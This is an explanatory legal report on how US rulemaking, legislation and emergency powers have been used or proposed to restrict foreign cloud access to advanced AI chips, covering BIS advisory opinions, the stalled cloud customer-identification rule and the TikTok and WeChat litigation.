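# Rulemaking and legislation as ways to restrict foreign access to AI chips through the cloud, and how each is challenged in court

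## Renting chips abroad and the law of exports

The United States restricts exports of its most advanced AI chips to China and several other countries. The controls date from October 2022 and began as limits on where a seller could ship a chip. But a company can also train an AI model by renting chips in a data centre in a third country and using them over the internet. Lawyers use the term "remote access" for using a chip's computing power over a network without possessing the chip. It usually takes the form of infrastructure as a service (IaaS), in which a provider rents out computing capacity and the customer runs its own software on it.

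US officials have tried to restrict remote access to AI chips through proposed rules, rules that take effect before the public can comment, guidance, letters to companies and conditions on licences. Members of Congress have tried to pass a statute that would give those officials clear authority to do so. These routes differ in how long they take, how much they can cover, and how easily a court or a later administration can undo them. Many of the differences stem from export law, which Congress and the Commerce Department wrote mainly for goods crossing borders.

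### A cluster in Malaysia

ByteDance, the Chinese parent of TikTok, rents Nvidia chips in Malaysia from a company called Aolani Cloud. According to the technology news site The Decoder, a group of investors that includes the Singapore venture-capital firm K3 Ventures set up Aolani in late 2023, with a holding company in the Cayman Islands. Aolani has leased servers with Nvidia's H100 chips to ByteDance since February 2025. In March 2026 Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report of a much larger plan for about 500 Nvidia Blackwell systems, which would hold some 36,000 B200 chips and likely cost more than $2.5 billion. Aolani's hardware at the time was worth about $100 million.

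The division of roles matters for the law. Aivres, a server builder, supplies the machines, Aolani owns and operates them, and ByteDance uses them, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator*. It was not clear who was paying for the expansion. Aolani told the Journal that its customers do not own the chips and have no claim over them. Nvidia had no objection, and its spokesman said the export rules were meant to let companies build and run clouds in countries that are not under the controls.

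Delivering the racks to Malaysia is a movement of goods, so it falls under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the rules that the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues on exports of civilian goods with military uses. In January 2025 BIS issued a worldwide licence requirement for advanced chips, which would have covered Malaysia, but in May 2025 it announced that it would not enforce it. A narrower requirement stayed in force. A seller needed a licence to supply such chips to any company, wherever it was located, if its headquarters or its ultimate parent's headquarters was in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the EAR's list of countries under a US arms embargo, which includes China. BIS restated this in guidance of 31 May 2026, which the law firm Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*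 (2026) describes. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* also explains that BIS's promise not to enforce the worldwide requirement did not extend to the narrower one, because the narrower one was older.

The seller would have needed a licence if ByteDance or a Malaysian subsidiary had bought the racks, but Aolani could receive them without one if its ownership is as reported.

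Law firms that advise on export controls generally saw no licence requirement for remote use of chips abroad, such as by ByteDance's engineers. In July, Freshfields wrote in *Remote Access or Remote Possibility* (2026) that "US export controls do not generally prohibit" the sale of such access, even to customers in places where the chips themselves could not be sent without a licence. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) describes the earlier law the same way. BIS's new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, requires a licence for chips bound for data centres that supply large amounts of computing to companies with Chinese parents, and for most shipments to Malaysia. The same document makes assertions about the legal status of earlier rentals that Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues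 Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls "significant but contestable". The prevailing professional opinion is therefore that the older rentals were lawful, but this is not settled law.

Customers don't need a fast connection to use chips abroad, because they can carry their data there. OODA Loop's *Chinese AI Companies Dodge U.S. Chip Curbs*, summarising the Wall Street Journal, describes four engineers who flew from Beijing to Malaysia in early March 2025, each with 15 hard drives in a suitcase. The drives held 80 terabytes of training data. Their employer had rented about 300 servers with advanced Nvidia chips, and the engineers planned to build a model there and take it home, while the chips stayed in Malaysia. Malaysia's government said in June that it was verifying the reports, according to an AFP story in Fortune, *Malaysia is verifying media reports* (2025).

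### BIS and the licensing system

BIS gets its powers from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), which authorises the President to control exports of "dual-use" items, meaning those with both civilian and military applications. The President delegated this work to the Commerce Department. Separately, the State Department licenses weapons under the Arms Export Control Act, and the Treasury administers sanctions against countries and persons (Cremean, 2025, *AI Export Controls*).

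A company that wants to ship an item abroad first classifies it. Each entry on BIS's Commerce Control List has a classification number. Advanced AI chips fall under 3A090, and computers that contain them under 4A090. The number and the destination together show whether the shipment needs a licence. The company must also check who will receive the item and what for, because BIS bases some licence requirements on the user or the use. A requirement based on use is called an end-use control. The planned use triggers it whatever the destination, and it can cover items that are not on the list. If the shipment needs a licence and no standing exception covers it, the company applies to BIS, which decides under a published review policy.

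This system covers many items outside the United States. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) lists what counts as "subject to the EAR": everything located in the United States, US-origin items anywhere, foreign-made items with enough controlled US content, and certain foreign products made directly from US technology or software. A chip made in Taiwan to an American design can therefore stay under BIS's jurisdiction while it is in Malaysia.

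BIS could already require a licence to move the chip into Malaysia or out again, so being abroad did not put the chip outside BIS's authority. The doubt was whether Congress had also given BIS authority over renting it out.

### What Congress defined as an export

ECRA covers three acts, which are defined in the U.S. Code's *Export Control Reform* chapter. An "export" includes "the shipment or transmission of the item out of the United States", in any manner, and the release of technology or source code relating to the item to a foreign person inside the United States, which practitioners call a deemed export. A "reexport" is a shipment or transmission of the item from one foreign country to another, or a release of such technology or source code to a foreign person outside the United States. An "in-country transfer" is "a change in the end-use or end user of the item" within a single foreign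 country.

All three apply to an "item", which Congress defined as "a commodity, software, or technology". The definition does not mention services. Technology includes information necessary for the development, production or use of an item.

Delivering the servers for the Malaysian cluster is an export or a reexport, depending on where they were shipped from. When ByteDance starts a training run, no commodity moves, and Aolani need not hand over any source code or technical information about the chips. In-country transfer comes closest to covering the rental, since a new tenant could be considered a new end user. But when BIS answered questions about cloud computing in 2009 and 2014, it treated the customer as someone buying a service rather than as a new end user.

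Congress wrote that export and reexport "include" the listed acts, while in-country transfer "means" the one act described. BIS can therefore argue that the definitions of export and reexport also cover acts Congress did not list. The argument is not strong, because every listed example involves an item leaving a country or information reaching a foreign person, and a rental need not involve either.

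Congress also let the President control "specific activities of United States persons, wherever located", for purposes such as preventing the spread of weapons of mass destruction. This power can reach pure services, but only when an American person or company performs them. The chapter also opens with a restraint, stating that US policy is to use export controls "only after full consideration of the impact on the economy". The Congressional Research Service noted in *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Initiative* (2019) that these controls have been controversial for decades because it is difficult to balance security against export competitiveness.

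### The advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014

The view that renting is not exporting goes back to a BIS advisory opinion, a letter explaining how the EAR apply to a company's situation. Any company can request one. BIS publishes the opinions it thinks may interest others on its *Advisory Opinions* page, sometimes with names removed, and three of them concern the cloud.

In October 2008 a company asked about "grid" and "cloud" computing, then new terms, in which customers stored data or ran pre-determined programs on a provider's machines and the provider could not see what they were running. BIS (2009) replied on 13 January that supplying computational capacity is not subject to the EAR, because the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". The reasoning rests wholly on the words "shipping" and "transmitting", since the customer uses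 the machine without receiving it. If the provider also sends the customer controlled software, or manuals and technical advice that are not public, those are ordinary exports.

The company asked four more questions. One was whether a provider is the exporter when a foreign customer downloads controlled data, produced by the customer's computation, from a US server. BIS said it is not, unless it acts as the customer's agent, because the customer gets the primary benefit. But the EAR define an exporter as a person in the United States, so the foreign customer could not be the exporter either, and BIS did not say who was.

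BIS again said no when asked whether a provider must check its customers' nationality, because the service lay outside the EAR. It made an exception under a separate provision, section 744.6, which requires US persons to get a licence before performing any service they know will directly assist certain missile, chemical or biological weapons work. BIS confirmed that cloud computing counts as a service under this provision. Knowledge includes "an awareness of a high probability", so a provider cannot avoid the requirement by ignoring signs that a customer is very likely doing such work. BIS also warned that Treasury sanctions might apply to some customers.

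The remaining answer, which has had less attention, concerned certain computers that exporters could then ship without an individual licence under a standing exception named APP. The exception applied on condition that nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria did not gain access to the machines, "either physically or computationally". BIS said that the condition still applied when the computer was in a data centre, "even if the computer or software will be used to provide a service" outside the EAR. So BIS had already restricted remote use before 2009 by attaching a condition to the shipment of the hardware. It relaxed the condition only where a cloud spread each job over many machines and nobody could tell which customer was using which machine. That is not obviously the case for a tenant that leases whole racks of identified servers for months, as AI developers do.

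The second opinion, of 11 January 2011, dealt with the provider's own staff. A cloud company in the United States may employ foreign nationals as system administrators, and some of its customers may store export-controlled technical data on its servers. BIS concluded that the company did not need deemed export licences for those employees. Latham & Watkins explain the reasoning as an extension of the 2009 opinion: the provider is not the exporter of what its users put on the network or take off it, so it does not need an exporter's licences. Burns (2011) was not convinced, and wrote in *Once More Unto the Breach*, a post on his export law blog, that BIS had gone into battle with cloud computing again "and yet again there is no clear victor". *Cloud Computing* (2013), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, observed that BIS was still the only principal US export agency to have issued formal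 guidance on the subject.

In September 2014 someone asked BIS about what it called cloud-based storefronts, now usually known as software as a service, where customers use an application on a remote server without downloading it. The software in question included encryption products that needed a licence for some foreign government customers. BIS applied the 2009 reasoning in its *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), dated 13 November. The foreign user sends data to the server and gets processed data back, so "there is no export of software", although there might be an export of technology. Without an export, there was no basis for requiring a licence. BIS added that a company could lawfully export the encryption software to a private operator in most countries to set up a storefront there, and that if government users then worked with it remotely, "no reexport of the software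 would take place".

That last step is close to the Malaysian arrangement, in which a private operator abroad lawfully receives a controlled item, and a customer who would have needed a licence to receive it uses it remotely.

It is unclear how much legal weight the three letters carry. Latham & Watkins notes that they were fact-specific, dealt mainly with the duties of providers, and were never meant as a comprehensive set of rules. In the 2009 letter, BIS itself warned that different facts may lead to different obligations. BIS also wrote all three before ECRA existed, as interpretations of its own regulations, and an agency can change its interpretation. However, the industry relied on the letters for more than fifteen years, and when Congress defined "export" in 2018, it referred to shipment, transmission and release but did not mention remote use.

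### How a rule comes to be

BIS can change its position in several ways, and so can Congress. The Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946 sets the default steps for federal agencies.

In law, "formal rulemaking" means a trial-like proceeding that an agency must hold only when a statute requires it to make the rule "on the record after opportunity for an agency hearing". An official presides, interested parties submit evidence and may cross-examine witnesses, and the agency must base its decision only on the hearing record. The Supreme Court read such requirements narrowly in *United States v. Florida East Coast Railway* (1973), and agencies have seldom used the procedure since. None of the attempts to restrict remote access to chips has involved it, though people often use the term for any rule that an agency publishes officially.

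The ordinary route is notice-and-comment rulemaking, which lawyers, confusingly, also call informal rulemaking:

1. The agency drafts a proposal. For significant rules, the White House budget office usually reviews it.
2. The agency publishes the proposal in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, with the legal authority it relies on.
3. Anyone may send comments, commonly for 30 to 60 days.
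4. The agency reads the comments, answers the significant ones and revises the text if it sees reason to.
5. It publishes a final rule with an explanation, and normally waits at least 30 days before the rule takes effect.

The APA sets no deadline for the steps between a proposed rule and a final one, and an agency can leave a proposal at the comment stage for years or drop it. BIS has used this process for the cloud at least once. In June 2015 it proposed a provision on storing controlled technology and source code on remote servers, and it adopted the provision in June 2016. This took a year even though the change was uncontroversial and industry wanted it. Under the provision, uploading such material is not an export if the material is unclassified, the sender encrypts it end to end to a set standard, and nobody deliberately stores it in a D:5 country. The export happens only when someone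 gives a foreign person the means to read it.

An interim final rule takes effect at once or soon after publication, and the agency invites comments while the rule is already binding. Under the APA an agency needs a reason to do this, such as "good cause" for skipping the comment stage, or the exemption for military and foreign affairs functions. BIS released its original chip controls as an interim final rule on 7 October 2022 and addressed the comments a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). That document was itself an interim final rule with a new request for comments, so readers can infer little from the word "interim" about how long a rule will last. The November 2026 rule followed the same pattern. BIS filed it for public inspection on a Monday, it took effect that Thursday, and the comment period runs until 19 January 2027.

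BIS can also skip public comment. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), published on 15 January, changed how the agency judges applications to export certain semiconductors. BIS issued it directly as a final rule. Guidance and letters to individual companies require even less process.

Legislation is the slowest route. A member introduces a bill, a committee considers it, and the House and Senate must both pass it in identical words. The President then signs or vetoes it, and two thirds of each chamber can override a veto. A Congress lasts two years, and a bill not enacted by then dies and must be reintroduced. The Remote Access Security Act, which would add remote access to ECRA, has passed the House twice without becoming law. Even if a bill is enacted, a statute that authorizes an agency to set controls but doesn't set them itself has no practical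 effect on companies until the agency writes a rule.

### ECRA's exemption from notice and comment

Most agencies must justify issuing an interim final rule, but BIS is free to issue one because Congress exempted its functions under the export-control part of ECRA from the APA's rulemaking requirements (50 U.S.C. § 4821). BIS need not publish a proposal, take comments or wait 30 days before a rule takes effect. Section 4821 also exempts these functions from the APA's ordinary provisions on court review.

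Congress instead requires only that the President notify the Senate Banking Committee and the House Foreign Affairs Committee before changing the regulations, and explain the intent and rationale of each change. The committees cannot block a change at that stage, but they can hold hearings or try to legislate.

Section 4817 contains an exception for "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security. Congress required the President to run a continuing interagency process to identify these technologies so that the Commerce Department can control them, and the process must include notice and comment. Officials must also weigh how far foreign countries have developed the technology, how controls would affect its development in the United States, and whether controls would limit its spread abroad. Cremean bases her assessment of AI controls on these three factors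 and finds that controls on AI hardware have, at best, marginal benefits.

The exception covers only the identification of technologies under section 4817, and BIS has other powers under ECRA that carry no such condition. When the agency wrote its main chip controls in 2022 and 2023, it asked for public comment only after the controls were in effect or due to take effect. Taking comment afterward lets BIS act quickly, which matters when several months' warning would let buyers stockpile chips. But industry finds many of a rule's errors only after it has to comply, and the next administration can rewrite the rule just as quickly.

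### The emergency powers statute

Besides ECRA, the government can use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977. Once the President has declared a national emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes in large part from abroad, IEEPA lets him regulate or prohibit a wide range of transactions in property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. The Treasury's sanctions rest largely on this statute. The EAR did too for many years: an older export statute had lapsed, and successive presidents kept the regulations in force by declaring an emergency and renewing it annually, until Congress passed ECRA in 2018. IEEPA is attractive for regulating cloud computing because it lets the President regulate a transaction itself, and a contract to rent computing time to a foreign customer is a transaction whether or not anything crosses a border.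 BIS's powers under ECRA depend mostly on something happening to an item.

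## The cloud customer-identification rule, proposed in 2024

The Commerce Department's plan to regulate cloud providers under IEEPA began as a measure against hackers. On 19 January 2021, the last full day of his first term, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 13984, *Executive Order on Taking Additional Steps to Address the National Emergency*. He relied on IEEPA and on a national emergency over malicious cyber activity declared in April 2015. Foreign hackers had been renting servers from American companies to steal data and trade secrets, then moving to new ones before investigators could trace them. Some rented through foreign resellers of American cloud capacity, which might not record who their customers are. Trump gave Commerce 180 days to propose rules requiring American IaaS providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers, as banks already do.

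Commerce missed the deadline. This had no legal consequence because outsiders generally cannot sue to enforce an executive order's timetable. On 24 September 2021 Commerce published an advance notice of proposed rulemaking, an optional early step in which an agency asks the public questions before drafting a rule. The notice, U.S. Department of Commerce's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2021), drew 21 comments. Commerce published nothing further on the proposal for more than two years, though the White House listed it among Commerce's tasks in its 2023 plan for carrying out the national cybersecurity strategy.

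On 30 October 2023 President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, a wide-ranging order on AI that added two requirements to the planned rule. Providers would also have to report foreign customers who trained large AI models and make their foreign resellers verify customers. Biden gave Commerce 90 days to propose the reporting rules. BIS filed its proposal on the 88th day and published it on 29 January 2024. The proposal discusses the 2021 comments at length, and those predate the AI provisions, so BIS had probably already drafted the customer-identification part.

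### What the proposal would have required

BIS's proposal, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), covered any US person offering IaaS, including US resellers. Some commenters had argued in 2021 that Trump's order did not cover foreign subsidiaries, and BIS agreed to leave them out. An American cloud company could therefore have served foreign customers without verifying their identities by using a Singapore subsidiary that owned its own servers. If its ownership is as reported, Aolani, which rents Nvidia chips to ByteDance in Malaysia, would also have had no duties under the rule.

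Each covered provider would have needed a written customer identification programme. Before opening an account for a foreign customer, it would have had to collect:

- the customer's name and address, and the places where it would use the service
- its means of payment, email address and telephone number
- the internet addresses from which it reached or managed the account
- the same details for its beneficial owners, meaning individuals who control the customer or own at least 25 percent of it.

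The provider could have checked identities through documents or other methods, as long as it formed a reasonable belief about who the customer was. It would have had to keep the records for two years after the account closed or was last used, and certify its programme to Commerce every year. If it learned that a foreign reseller had no adequate programme and had not fixed the problem, it would have had 30 days to end the relationship. A provider that persuaded Commerce it had a good programme for deterring abuse would have been exempt from most of these duties, but not from the AI reports.

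A provider would have had 15 days to report a transaction that could result in a foreign person training a large AI model that might be capable of assisting "malicious cyber-enabled activity". The provider would have had to name the customer and give the estimated number of computing operations, the start and end dates, the main type of AI chip, and the arrangements for protecting the finished model from theft. The rule would have covered transactions even if the customer did not pay in cash. In one of BIS's examples, an American company invests in a foreign company partly by giving it computing credits, and has reason to believe that the foreign company will use them to train such a model.

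BIS did not say how large a model had to be to trigger reporting. Biden's order contained a temporary test, which included a threshold of 10^26 computing operations, and BIS planned to set the technical conditions later in "interpretive rules". The APA lets agencies issue interpretive rules without public comment, but only to explain existing duties. BIS described its future conditions as binding, and they would have determined which providers had to report. A provider could have objected that such a threshold itself needs notice and comment. A federal appeals court accepted a similar argument in *Hoctor v. Department of Agriculture* (1996), which concerned a requirement that fences around dangerous animals be at least eight feet high.

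The reports would have given Commerce information but no power to stop a training run, which would have required one of two "special measures". Under the first, the Commerce Secretary could ban or restrict accounts for foreign persons in a foreign country after finding that a significant number of people there were supplying or obtaining American IaaS for malicious cyber activity. The second applied to a particular foreign person with a pattern of such conduct. For either measure, the Secretary had to consult the Secretaries of State, Defense, the Treasury and Homeland Security, the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence, and weigh the harm to American providers and legitimate business. A measure would have expired after 365 days unless the Secretary extended it. BIS's explanation and draft text conflicted on timing. According to the explanation, a determination would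 take effect 30 days after publication, but under the draft text providers would have at least 180 days to act on it.

The proposed rule defined malicious cyber activity as unauthorised attempts to compromise computer systems or the information on them. Training a commercial chatbot does not fit that definition, so a Chinese company could have kept training one on servers in Virginia as long as its provider filed the report. The proposal was therefore a weak control on access to chips, but it would have given the government a systematic view of who was renting American computing power for large training runs.

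### Costs and objections

BIS estimated the rule's annualised cost to American companies at between $270,672 and $171.7 million. The range is wide mainly because BIS did not know how many companies the rule would cover. It could identify about 25 providers. For the upper bound it added all 1,812 telecommunications resellers in the 2020 census figures, though it acknowledged that most probably don't resell cloud services. The rest of the gap came from different assumptions about staff hours and how many companies already checked their customers.

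BIS's estimate included the time of managers and lawyers but not lost sales, although commenters had warned in 2021 that foreign customers might move to providers headquartered abroad. BIS had no figure for the number of foreign resellers, which providers treat as confidential, and could not put a value on the rule's benefits. It also miscalculated the government's own cost as $409,200. The formula printed beside that figure (500 notifications, two officials, ten hours each, $102.30 an hour) comes to $1,023,000.

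The comment period closed on 29 April 2024. The i2Coalition (2024), a trade association of internet infrastructure companies, wrote of "grave concerns" and "a number of fatal flaws", and argued that the rule would harm a wide range of internet businesses, the privacy of users around the world and ultimately national security. Its members would have borne much of the cost, so its opposition is unsurprising. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, shared the government's aim of keeping foreign hackers off American clouds, but concluded in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) that deficiencies in the proposed measures would make them ineffective.

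Some commenters had already told Commerce in 2021 that serious hackers know how to get past identity checks. BIS had little room to respond, because stricter checks would have cost legitimate customers and providers more. It had considered requiring national identification numbers but dropped the idea as unduly burdensome. Privacy law also limited BIS, because providers would have been collecting personal details on customers in Europe, where the General Data Protection Regulation restricts what companies may do with such data. Commenters also asked BIS not to disrupt talks then under way on transatlantic data flows.

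### Where the time went

| Event | Date | Time since the previous event |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 13984 | 19 January 2021 | |
| Advance notice | 24 September 2021 | 248 days |
| Executive Order 14110 | 30 October 2023 | 766 days |
| Proposed rule | 29 January 2024 | 91 days |
| End of comment period | 29 April 2024 | 91 days |
| Still no final rule | 5 December 2026 | 950 days |

In nearly six years of rulemaking, the public had 91 days to comment on the proposal. Most of the remaining time passed inside the government and is only partly documented in the public record. Officials had to read the 2021 comments, draft a text that covers cybersecurity, privacy and AI, and clear it with other agencies, several of which have a formal role in granting exemptions and choosing special measures.

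The White House reviews significant rules under Executive Order 12866, issued in 1993. The agency sends its draft to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, part of the White House budget office. Staff there examine the draft and its cost analysis, circulate it to other departments, and may ask for changes or send it back. The order allows 90 days for the review, with extensions. The cloud proposal was a significant rule, and the final version would need a second review. In early December 2026, the office's public list, *Executive Order Review Search Results*, showed 187 rules awaiting review across the government.

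The Regulatory Flexibility Act also requires an agency to analyse a rule's effect on small businesses, which in this case included 99 percent of the telecommunications resellers. Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, nobody can be penalised for ignoring a federal demand for information unless the budget office has approved it. BIS therefore had to estimate the burden of every form and record. Its three estimates total about 457,000 hours: 245,229 to set up the programmes, 84,494 to update and certify them, and 127,328 to deal with foreign resellers and process reports.

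Answering the comments takes time too. A court can set a rule aside as arbitrary if the agency ignored a serious objection, so officials write their answers with a lawsuit in mind.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has measured how long rulemaking takes elsewhere in the government. In 2009 it published case studies of 16 completed rules, which took about four years on average from the start of work to the final rule, with a range of about one year to nearly 14. In 2012 it examined 58 significant standards that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration issued between 1981 and 2010. Those took more than seven years on average, with a range of 15 months to 19 years. The first sample is too small to represent the whole government, and the second comes from an agency known for slow rulemaking.

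The cloud rule has been in progress for almost five years and eleven months, which is longer than the first average but not yet as long as the second. GAO counted only rules that agencies finished, so its averages exclude dropped proposals and understate the risk of choosing this route.

### After the comment period

BIS kept the rule on its agenda through 2024. The rule appears in the agenda lists that Export Compliance Daily reproduced in July, in *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews New Emerging Tech, US Persons Controls* (2024), and in December, in *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews New Emerging Tech Controls, AI Chip Rule* (2024).

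Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. That removed the stated basis for the AI reports and the duties concerning foreign resellers. IEEPA gives its powers to the President, so Commerce can use them only as far as he has delegated them. Trump's 2021 order, which instructed Commerce to propose customer identification and special measures, remained in force. The policy database AGORA collected a copy of the proposal in March 2025, and its entry, *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, describes the rule as proposed but not enacted.

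The Unified Agenda is the government's published list of rules in preparation. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *2026 Unified Agenda of Regulations* covers November 2025 to October 2026, and the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg summarised its trade entries in July 2026. The cloud rule is not among the short-term, long-term, completed or withdrawn actions in that summary. It may still be on the full agenda, since the firm covered only rules affecting international trade. One long-term entry concerns "risks posed by certain transactions involving data centers", but Commerce did not expect to act on it within a year.

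The proposal looks dormant, with no sign of a final rule or a formal withdrawal. According to Miller Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026), BIS seemed relatively inactive for most of the first year and a half of Trump's second term, amid heavy staff turnover and a long government shutdown, and it retreated from some other proposed restrictions.

Agencies sometimes publicly withdraw stalled proposals. On 5 October 2026 the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, or FinCEN (2026), withdrew two proposals on digital currencies. One, from December 2020, would have required financial institutions to verify customers, keep records and report certain transactions. The other would have imposed a special measure on services that mix customers' funds to hide where the money came from. FinCEN cited public comments and the administration's deregulatory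 agenda.

Commerce could still finalise the cloud rule, but it would have to update its analysis, which relies on company counts from 2020, and remove the AI provisions or justify them again. It could not turn the proposal into a ban on renting chips to Chinese companies in the final rule, because courts require a final rule to be a "logical outgrowth" of the proposal, meaning that readers could have anticipated the change and commented on it.

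### Why an agency might choose notice and comment under IEEPA

BIS used the slower notice-and-comment process partly because it had to. It noted in the proposal that both presidents had ordered the Secretary to propose regulations "for notice and comment". BIS also couldn't use ECRA's exemption from the APA, which it later used for its remote access rule, because the cloud rule rested on IEEPA.

An agency using IEEPA without such an order can try two exceptions in the APA. The rulemaking requirements do not apply to the extent that a rule involves "a military or foreign affairs function of the United States". The Treasury regularly cites this exception when it issues sanctions regulations, which take effect without prior comment. An agency can also skip the proposal for "good cause" if it finds that notice and comment would be "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest".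 GAO reported in 2012 that agencies had issued about 35 percent of major rules between 2003 and 2010 without first publishing a proposal, most often citing good cause.

A court may reject an agency's use of these exceptions after the rule has taken effect. In July 2019 the Justice and Homeland Security Departments issued an interim rule that denied asylum to most migrants who had crossed another country on the way to the southern border without seeking protection there. They argued that the foreign-affairs exception applied because the rule would help negotiations with Mexico and Central American governments, and that the good-cause exception applied because migrants would rush to the border during a comment period. On 30 June 2020 a federal judge in Washington rejected both arguments in *CAIR Coalition v. Trump* and vacated the rule. He held that a rule must "clearly and directly" involve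 foreign affairs, and that an indirect effect on negotiations was not enough. He also found too little evidence that migrants would rush to the border.

The cloud rule probably would not have qualified for either exception to notice and comment. Its focus on foreign customers and foreign threats helps the foreign-affairs argument, but American companies would have had to carry it out, and they would have had to question their American customers too in order to find out who was foreign. Good cause would have been harder still to show, because Barack Obama had declared the underlying emergency in 2015 and Commerce had taken three years to propose a rule under the order. Taking comments also let BIS correct the text before anyone could sue over it, but it could not protect the rule from a claim that IEEPA did not authorise it. Such claims have succeeded against other uses of the statute.

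Commerce could have put the cloud rule into effect as an interim final rule, as it did with another IEEPA rule. In November 2019 it proposed procedures for blocking purchases of technology from companies tied to foreign adversaries. After taking comments, it published an interim final rule on 19 January 2021, the day Trump signed the cloud order. That rule took effect in March 2021, and Commerce used it in June 2024 to ban sales of antivirus software by the Russian company Kaspersky. Commerce answered the second round of comments and published the final version only in December 2024, effective on 4 February 2025 (U.S. Department of Commerce, 2024).

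## Emergency powers in court: TikTok, WeChat and tariffs

Commerce never finished its customer-identification rule, so no court has decided whether IEEPA lets the government control cloud rentals. But courts have ruled on other uses of the statute, including a 2020 ban that would have stopped American companies from hosting TikTok.

IEEPA lets the President "regulate" or "prohibit" acquiring, using, transferring or exporting property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest, as well as "transactions involving" that property. The power covers people and property subject to US jurisdiction. Unlike ECRA's definition of an export, IEEPA explicitly covers the use of property.

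Congress barred the President from regulating, "directly or indirectly", personal communications that transfer nothing of value, most humanitarian donations, imports and exports of information, or ordinary travel. The exception for personal communications dates from the original 1977 statute. Congress added the exception for information in 1988, and it covers publications, films, photographs, news feeds and similar "informational materials" in any format, including those for sale.

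### The TikTok and WeChat orders

On 6 August 2020 Trump signed orders against two Chinese-owned apps, ByteDance's TikTok and Tencent's WeChat. He relied on an emergency he had declared in May 2019 over foreign communications technology. He found that the Chinese Communist Party could obtain Americans' data through the apps and use them to censor content and spread disinformation.

Each order banned transactions with the app's parent company and gave the Commerce Secretary 45 days to specify which ones. The lists, published on 18 September, banned app stores from distributing or updating either app in the United States and banned companies from supplying the apps with internet hosting and related network services. TikTok's hosting ban, due to start on 12 November, would have prevented cloud companies from selling that service to ByteDance.

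| Ban | Plaintiffs | Court | Injunction | Days after the order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WeChat, all bans | Users | San Francisco | 19 September 2020 | 44 |
| TikTok, app stores | TikTok and ByteDance | Washington | 27 September 2020 | 52 |
| TikTok, hosting and other bans | Users | Philadelphia | 30 October 2020 | 85 |
| TikTok, hosting and other bans | TikTok and ByteDance | Washington | 7 December 2020 | 123 |

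None of the bans took effect. The WeChat users sued on 21 August, before Commerce had said what it would prohibit. They included a nonprofit formed for the lawsuit and several people and businesses. They argued that the ban violated the First and Fifth Amendments and a religious freedom statute, and that it exceeded the authority granted by IEEPA. A later version of the complaint added a claim that the ban violated the APA.

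In *U.S. WeChat Users Alliance v. Trump* (2020), Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California granted the injunction on First Amendment grounds. WeChat had 19 million regular users in the United States. Many Chinese speakers had no other practical way to reach their community, because China blocks most Western alternatives and many Chinese speakers know little English. One plaintiff ran a mental health charity that served more than 400 people through the app. Beeler accepted that China's activities raised serious security concerns but found "scant little evidence" that banning WeChat for everyone would address them. The government could have barred the app from official devices instead, as Australia had done for its defence agency.

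The users did not persuade her on IEEPA because, on the record before her, she could not conclude that cutting off technical support for the app amounted to prohibiting personal communications. Her ruling on speech was also provisional, since courts in her region can grant an injunction when plaintiffs raise "serious questions" and would suffer much more from losing at that stage than the government would.

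TikTok and ByteDance sued on 18 September and obtained an injunction nine days later, a few hours before the app-store ban was due to begin. In *TikTok Inc. v. Trump* (2020), Judge Carl Nichols of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia based his decision on the two exceptions in IEEPA and did not need to decide the constitutional claims.

The government argued that it was restricting only transactions between businesses, not TikTok's users. Nichols replied that Congress had also forbidden indirect regulation. He reasoned that the purpose and effect of the bans was to reduce the number of American users to zero, and that those users exchanged films, photographs and news with people abroad. He added that the exception expressly covers commercial materials, so Congress must have meant it to protect some business transactions.

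The government argued that the exception for personal communications didn't cover messages on TikTok, because users' presence benefited the platform and the messages therefore transferred something of value. Nichols pointed out that a mailed letter also has some value to the company that carries it, so this reading would leave the exception protecting almost nothing.

He took more seriously the government's warning that his reading would leave the President unable to stop a foreign government from dominating American data services. He wrote that there was "something to this argument", but found no support for it in the statute.

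Three TikTok creators sued separately in federal court in Philadelphia, in *Marland v. Trump*. On 30 October, Judge Wendy Beetlestone blocked the remaining bans. She cited a congressional report's explanation that legislators had included the words "directly or indirectly" to give the information exception "a broad scope".

Nichols reached the same result in December. He found that the government's aims included stopping exports of data to China and imports of propaganda, according to the American Society of International Law's ASIL Insights (2021). He also found that Commerce had probably violated the APA by failing to consider workable alternatives to a ban, as the law firm Wiley explains in *Another Court Loss for President’s TikTok Ban, Questions Loom About the Future*.

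The government appealed, arguing that its bans were not aimed at the content of communications. President Biden revoked both orders in June 2021, before any appeals court had ruled. The decisions are therefore preliminary rulings by trial judges, which no other court has to follow. Congress later acted against TikTok through a statute that did not rely on IEEPA.

### Tornado Cash and the meaning of "property"

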